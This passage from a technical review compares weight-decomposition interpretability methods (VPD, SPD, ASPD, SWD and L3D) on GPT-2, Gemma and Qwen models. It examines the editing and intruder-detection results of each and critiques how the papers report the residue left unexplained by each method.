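One of the developers later edited the same model by changing a single number, the strength of one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. The best setting reversed its sign. Four German tokens were enough to find a setting that reduced the model's predictions of German to the level of a uniform guess, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. LoRAs needed 32 tokens for the same result and often made the model worse at French and Spanish, which the edit barely affected. The comparison favors the edit, because VPD had already processed a lot of German during the decomposition. The edit also made the model worse at Italian, and a closer look at the subcomponent's examples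 suggested that it was not purely German.

Both edits succeeded without a complete account of the model. To make such an edit, a researcher needs only one subcomponent whose function roughly matches its label, even if the rest of the decomposition is wrong or incomplete. Both edits were also made to a four-layer model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper on a competing method, reports that VPD's subcomponents become uninterpretable and work poorly for editing in larger models.

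## Larger pretrained models, with and without the weight-sum term

The model in the VPD study is about half the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers have decomposed weights in models up to 400 times as large as VPD's, although they decomposed only one matrix in the largest ones. Some also dropped the weight-sum condition, so their results may show what it contributes.

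### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

In November 2025, about six months before the VPD study, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small. Their dataset was two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They allowed 768 subcomponents per matrix and trained for 20,000 steps.

The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were active in only one of the sentences: two at "obe" and "Bryant", and one at "Woods". To test these, Christensen and Smith removed the matching direction from the original matrix,

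$$W'=W-(\hat u^{\top}W\hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^{\top},$$

where $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ are the subcomponent's two vectors scaled to length 1. The correct sport became much less likely, while 100 other facts were far less affected. For Bryant, they had to remove a direction at both names to get the full effect. The edited link ran only from athlete to sport, since the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

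This is decent evidence that the directions matter, but it tests little else about the decomposition. The factor $\hat u^{\top}W\hat v$ comes from the original matrix, so the edit would be the same if the subcomponent were twice or half as large. Christensen and Smith published the weight-sum error and the output error for their toy induction model but not for GPT-2, and they did not try adversarial masks on either model.

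With only two sentences to explain, something close to a lookup table becomes a practical danger. A few rank-one pieces in the last layer could write "golf" straight into the residual stream, while unused subcomponents cancel them in the weight sum. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this: one layer, the last, kept more active subcomponents than it needed so that the others could be nearly empty. They countered it by masking a random subset of the layers at each step and running the original weights in the rest. An invented mechanism then has to work alongside the real ones. (Bushnaq and colleagues later described this as work on a single layer, although the procedure draws on several.)

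Vigouroux and Sharkey identified a gap in this fix. The two sentences contain fewer than 20 tokens, so the activations entering a matrix with 768 input dimensions span fewer than 20 directions. In all other directions, the weight sum sets the total, but the data doesn't determine how the subcomponents divide it. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a decomposition of this kind on a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The decomposition reproduced the completions "np" and "pd", but removing any of its subcomponents badly disturbed the model on ordinary text.

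Narrow data also make the list of subcomponents look shorter than it should, because training can merge two mechanisms into one rank-one piece if they always act together at fixed strengths in the chosen texts. On the four-layer VPD model, Vigouroux and Sharkey's method needed 77 subcomponents for the two import prompts, while the full VPD decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. The 96 subcomponents for GPT-2 probably include similar mergers, which would be a residue in the description.

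### Activation features in place of the weight sum

An exact sum leaves the choice of pieces open, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) proposes using the network's activations to narrow it. In its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), an encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder turns the residual stream into a short list of active features. Each feature also switches one rank-one component on or off. For an input *x*, the components approximate the matrix's output as

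$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c,\qquad g_c\in\{0,1\},$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert Wx-\hat y\rVert^2+\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2,$$

where *r* is the residual-stream vector and $\hat r$ is its reconstruction from the same active features. Nothing requires the components to add up to *W*. There is no Delta component, and training never leaves unselected components partly on.

Without those requirements, parameter decomposition and transcoders are no longer distinct. ASPD's developers show that their formula becomes a transcoder for a single matrix if $v_c$ also determines when component *c* is on and the second loss term is dropped. For this reason, they count transcoders as parameter decomposition, and they used this version as a baseline.

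The decomposed matrices were the first MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Each method trained on two billion tokens, with a target of 32 active components per token out of 24,576 for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the other two models. One of the VPD baselines also used ASPD's local loss, which compares outputs at the matrix itself.

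The intruder score is the success rate on intruder detection, the odd-one-out test that Bushnaq and colleagues also used (chance is 0.2). To compute the editing score, the researchers start with a feature in a separate sparse autoencoder trained on the matrix's output, and subtract from the original matrix the components that seem to affect that feature most. They measure what share of the total change in features falls on that feature, then divide it by the share for randomly chosen components, so 1 means no better than random.

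| Method | Intruder, GPT-2 | Intruder, Gemma | Intruder, Qwen | Editing, GPT-2 | Editing, Gemma | Editing, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

VPD is at or near chance on the two larger models, and its components there overlap heavily. On Gemma, the average overlap between the sets of tokens on which two components are active is 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

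The editing results are less impressive than the ratios suggest. On Qwen, only 5.3 per cent of the total change from ASPD's edits fell on the target, although its developers write that the effects of an edit remain concentrated on the intended features. That is still a large share for one feature among 36,864. VPD's edits put 2.0 per cent on the target, so by this measure ASPD was less than three times as precise, although its ratio is seven times as high.

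The local loss also helped VPD less than the developers report. They write that it improved interpretability and diversity on all three models, but on Qwen the overlap between components rose from 0.18 to 0.24, and the gain in the intruder score was within the margin of error. On GPT-2, the local loss made editing much worse.

### Adding and removing the weight-sum loss

An appendix to the ASPD paper tests the weight-sum loss directly by adding it to the transcoder, which normally lacks it, and removing it from the version of VPD with the local loss. The matching score in the table measures whether a component's texts have the same subject as those of the output feature it affects most. A language model rates each pair from 1 to 3, and the score is this rating minus the average for random pairs.

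| Measure | Model | Transcoder, without | Transcoder, with | VPD, without | VPD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Intruder | Gemma | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Intruder | Qwen | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Matching | GPT-2 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Matching | Gemma | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Matching | Qwen | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
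| Editing | GPT-2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Editing | Gemma | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Editing | Qwen | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The weight-sum loss lowered the transcoder's intruder score on every model, most of all on Qwen. The matching score on GPT-2 rose, though within the margin of error, and editing on Qwen hardly changed. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that VPD's losses noticeably degrade the transcoder on all three metrics, which is too strong for the weight-sum loss.

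On the other two models, the editing ratios fell by half, mostly because deleting random components became roughly twice as precise. The chosen edits were about as precise as before. On GPT-2, they put 4.9 per cent of the change on the target without the loss and 4.6 per cent with it. On Gemma, the figures were 1.2 and 1.3 per cent.

Removing the weight-sum loss from VPD made little difference to the intruder scores. ASPD's developers describe the versions of VPD without its special losses as less editable, but for the weight-sum loss this is true only on Gemma, where the ratio fell from 0.7 to zero. VPD's edits were no better than random with or without the loss, so this half of the experiment mainly compares two failed decompositions.

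Removing the loss also doesn't remove the weight-sum condition, because Delta still keeps the total exact. The masks still switch Delta off during training, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. This may be why removing the loss changed so little.

The transcoder has no Delta, so the weight-sum loss imposes a new constraint on it, and a conflict was to be expected. In the earlier example, the 100 full-strength latents add up to far more than the identity matrix, so a weight-sum loss would force training to shrink them or make other latents cancel them. Either change can make latents harder to interpret. The lower scores therefore fit the argument that a very sparse approximation to a linear map cannot also consist of parts of that map, but they do not show that the parts would have been worse explanations. The ASPD paper also does not report how close the transcoder's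 components came to adding up to *W* when trained with the loss.

The same example shows how an edit can go wrong when the pieces do not sum to the matrix. Subtracting one full-strength latent from the identity matrix removes its direction, as intended. Subtracting two neighbouring latents, which point in almost the same direction, removes that direction twice, so the matrix reverses the sign of inputs along it. ASPD's developers subtract up to 50 components for a single feature. Their results suggest that removing a direction more than once did not ruin the edits, but without a weight-sum constraint it remains possible.

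Training with masks harmed the transcoder more than the weight-sum loss did. When the developers randomly switched on unselected latents during training, the intruder score fell to 0.18 on GPT-2, 0.24 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. They still think this loss provides "important properties", including protection against feature splitting, and leave adapting it to ASPD for later work. When they applied ASPD to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components, they found many that respond to a token following a name, but only a few of these mattered. They suspect feature splitting, which weight decomposition was supposed to avoid.

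### Whether VPD fails on larger models

The VPD baselines were trained for the ASPD paper, and their setup differs from the original in ways that could hurt VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every matrix in the four-layer model at once. Each baseline here decomposes only one matrix, which in Gemma and Qwen is deep inside a much larger network. VPD's ablation losses measure changes in the network's final output, and removing parts of one matrix may barely change the output of such a large network. The baselines were also trained on two billion tokens instead of 13 billion.

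The network that predicts causal importance was also smaller, with five layers of width 1,024 for Gemma and Qwen instead of the original study's eight layers of width 2,048. It predicted almost as many importances (36,864 against 38,912), but all for the same matrix, which is probably easier. The network's smaller size alone seems unlikely to explain scores at chance.

On GPT-2, the VPD baseline looks reasonably sound. When ASPD's developers ignored importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, VPD's intruder score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, close to the transcoder's 0.54. The same change left VPD at 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. But VPD with the local loss reached 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. Both scores are clearly above chance, and the Gemma score is above the transcoder's 0.29. *Weights Read and Write Features* nonetheless describes VPD as failing to produce interpretable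 components on the larger models, with or without the local loss.

A second outside team had trouble with VPD for a similar reason. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, used it as a baseline on a single MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small. In its original form, VPD improved only after long training, then levelled off with an increase in cross-entropy still too large for a fair comparison with other methods, so they left this version out of their circuit tests. A version trained to match the matrix's own output did well enough to be included.

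Two teams have found that VPD's original training objective works poorly when applied to one matrix at a time. Neither used VPD to decompose a whole large model, as it was designed to do. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey still described the four-layer model as the largest for which anyone had a full-data decomposition.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to run VPD on a large model today, but they provide little evidence about residue. Intruder detection tests components one at a time, so a set of components can score well while missing half of what the matrix does. A complete set could also be unreadable. Comparing residues would require measuring the error in the weights and the error in the output when only the selected components run, and testing what the unselected components do.

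### Remainders without an exact sum

ASPD is designed to keep two remainders small: the part of the matrix's output that the active components do not produce, $Wx-\hat y$, and the part of the residual stream that the active features do not capture. Both change with every input, like the error of a sparse autoencoder. *Weights Read and Write Features* does not report the size of either remainder, or how much worse the model predicts text when the components replace the matrix. It also does not report the difference between *W* and the sum of its components, which the method is not designed to control. The published scores do not show whether ASPD's residue is smaller or larger than VPD's.

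Yan and colleagues measure theirs. Their method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), approximates a matrix by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W\approx AB=\sum_i A_{:,i}\,B_{i,:}.$$

Each term is a rank-one piece that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The user fixes the number of nonzero entries in advance, and the solver looks for the values that best reproduce the matrix's output on sample text. The replacement model runs on *AB* alone, so anything *AB* does not capture is lost.

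Yan and colleagues compared the version fitted to activations with one fitted directly to the weights, without text. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the version fitted to activations had a relative weight error of 0.415, against 0.366 for the one fitted to the weights. Despite its larger weight error, the version fitted to activations predicted text better when few nonzero entries were allowed. More of its error was in directions that the model's activations rarely use. A squared-error penalty on the weights, such as VPD's penalty on Delta, penalizes error equally in every direction.

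The errors add up when SWD replaces a whole model. For GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices (they count query, key and value as one) with factors containing about a third as many nonzero weights. The cross-entropy on held-out text was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after they adjusted the remaining weights to predict text better. This second step trains the replacement to predict text in its own way, rather than to match GPT-2's matrices or outputs, so the lower figure doesn't show that less of GPT-2 is left unexplained.

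Yan and colleagues also tested whether an exact sum helps find small circuits. They made two exact splits of one GPT-2 matrix, one by singular value decomposition and one with random perpendicular directions, and searched each for the pieces needed for four simple language tasks. Both needed more connections than SWD to preserve or disrupt the model's behaviour to the same degree. Their method of counting connections favours SWD, since a piece with no zeros uses all 3,840 of the matrix's inputs and outputs.

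SWD's circuit scores exclude the approximation error because Yan and colleagues compare each circuit with the full SWD replacement, not with the original model. They hold unselected pieces at their average activation. They limit the problem by comparing only methods whose cross-entropy before pruning differs by at most 0.001, but acknowledge that matching average loss does not guarantee agreement with the original model on every input. In their largest test, on one matrix of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, SWD again needed fewer connections than the alternatives.

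A different approach avoids the weights' values altogether. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients. Their method, L3D, takes the network's output on one input and measures its distance from the output on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes how this distance would change with each weight. If *h* is the resulting gradient, L3D looks for a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them suffice to rebuild it:

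$$h\approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,h.$$

Here $V^{\text{in}}$ measures how strongly each direction is present in the gradient, Λ keeps the strongest and sets the rest to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ holds the directions.

The remainder is the part of the gradient that the selected directions miss. On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the directions almost perfectly matched the features, but the error was 19 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this error to interference when several features are present at once, and expect it to be lower in larger networks.

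Even an error of zero would leave the weights unexplained. Each L3D direction has a length of 1, and its sign is arbitrary. For a network that computes 3*x*, L3D can find that the single weight matters, but the direction would be the same if the weight were 5. Because the directions are not portions of the weights, researchers cannot run the network using only a few of them and compare its output with the original. They can only nudge the original weights along a direction and see which outputs change. In the toy model, a large enough nudge switched off one feature, but Chrisman and colleagues caution that this is harder in networks with more complicated loss landscapes.

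### A Delta component that holds most of the model

Vigouroux and Sharkey keep the exact sum and use Delta to hold everything they do not want to explain. Their targeted method trains on two streams of text. On the target text, an optimiser removes Delta and the unimportant subcomponents in the most damaging way it can find, so the important subcomponents have to produce the output without them. On ordinary text, Delta is always fully on. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both streams but not to Delta, so training pushes any mechanism not needed for the target text into Delta.

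This solves much of the problem with decomposing two sentences in isolation. In the 12-layer model, the method found 248 subcomponents for the numpy and pandas prompts. Removing the ones specific to either prompt eliminated that prompt's completion, while the KL divergence on ordinary text stayed below 0.01 nats. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, after which the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised for such swaps, so their success is stronger evidence than another removal would be. However, the two prompts are short memorised sequences, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder to edit.

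They also tried a broader target, the style-sheet language CSS, on the four-layer VPD model. They obtained 1,638 subcomponents with about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition. When the model ran on these subcomponents alone, its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 nats on every other language they tried. The selected subcomponents were part of an exact weight sum, but they still left a sizeable residue in the output, even on the text they were meant to explain.

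Delta can also hide mechanisms that the model does use on the target text, because leaving backups off the list lowers the importance penalty. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a token. They randomly disabled one of its two attention layers during training, so that each layer learned to do the copying alone. Their method then missed many of the attention subcomponents, and Delta contained equivalents of the ones it did list.

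To look for such backups in the language models, they removed each subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a version running only the listed subcomponents. If the removal has little effect in the full model but does damage in the reduced one, something outside the list must be compensating for it. They found no sign of this for numpy and pandas, but some for CSS. The test works only for a small fraction of subcomponents, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and nobody has yet dealt with the problem in full decompositions. Removing the listed subcomponents to erase the model's knowledge of CSS might leave the backups in Delta running.
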